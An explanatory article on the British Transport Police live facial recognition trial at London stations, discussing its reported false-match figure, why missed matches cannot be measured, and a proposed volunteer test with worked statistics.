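A field trial tests a model on the operator's own cameras and crowd, but it can't measure missed matches unless somebody knows who walked past. British Transport Police began a trial of live face recognition at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition*. Cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist of people linked to serious offences, and officers review each alert. The system uses NEC's NeoFace M40 algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *UK police begins live facial recognition trials at railway stations*. In August the force extended the trial to November and into Underground stations, according to its announcement *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

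Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system produced one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests.

One false alert in 500,000 faces is a low rate, although with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 90,000. Regular commuters may account for many of the scans, so the number of different people is probably much smaller than 500,000. The rate applies only to this watchlist and threshold, and a longer list would produce more false alerts.

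The trial can't show how many wanted people the system missed. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) quotes an August police statement that no alert had led to a confirmed match, and that the force had deliberately set a high threshold to reduce misidentification. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist passed a camera, or perhaps some did and the threshold was too high for the system to flag them. Even if police knew that exactly ten had passed, a system with a 74% chance of missing each person would still have a 5% chance of missing all ten.

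Officers at the deployments also arrested four people wanted by other forces, without help from the system. The system missed these four if they were on the watchlist and walked past a working camera, but the statement doesn't cover either point.

Police could measure the miss rate by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them through the station at recorded times, both at rush hour and when it is quiet. The volunteers' watchlist photographs should be as old and as poor as those of the real suspects. If 200 volunteers each pass once and the system misses 40, the miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. Police could also save the volunteers' scores and calculate how many misses a lower threshold would have prevented. The miss rate for real suspects could still be higher, because some will look down, cover their faces or avoid the cameras.
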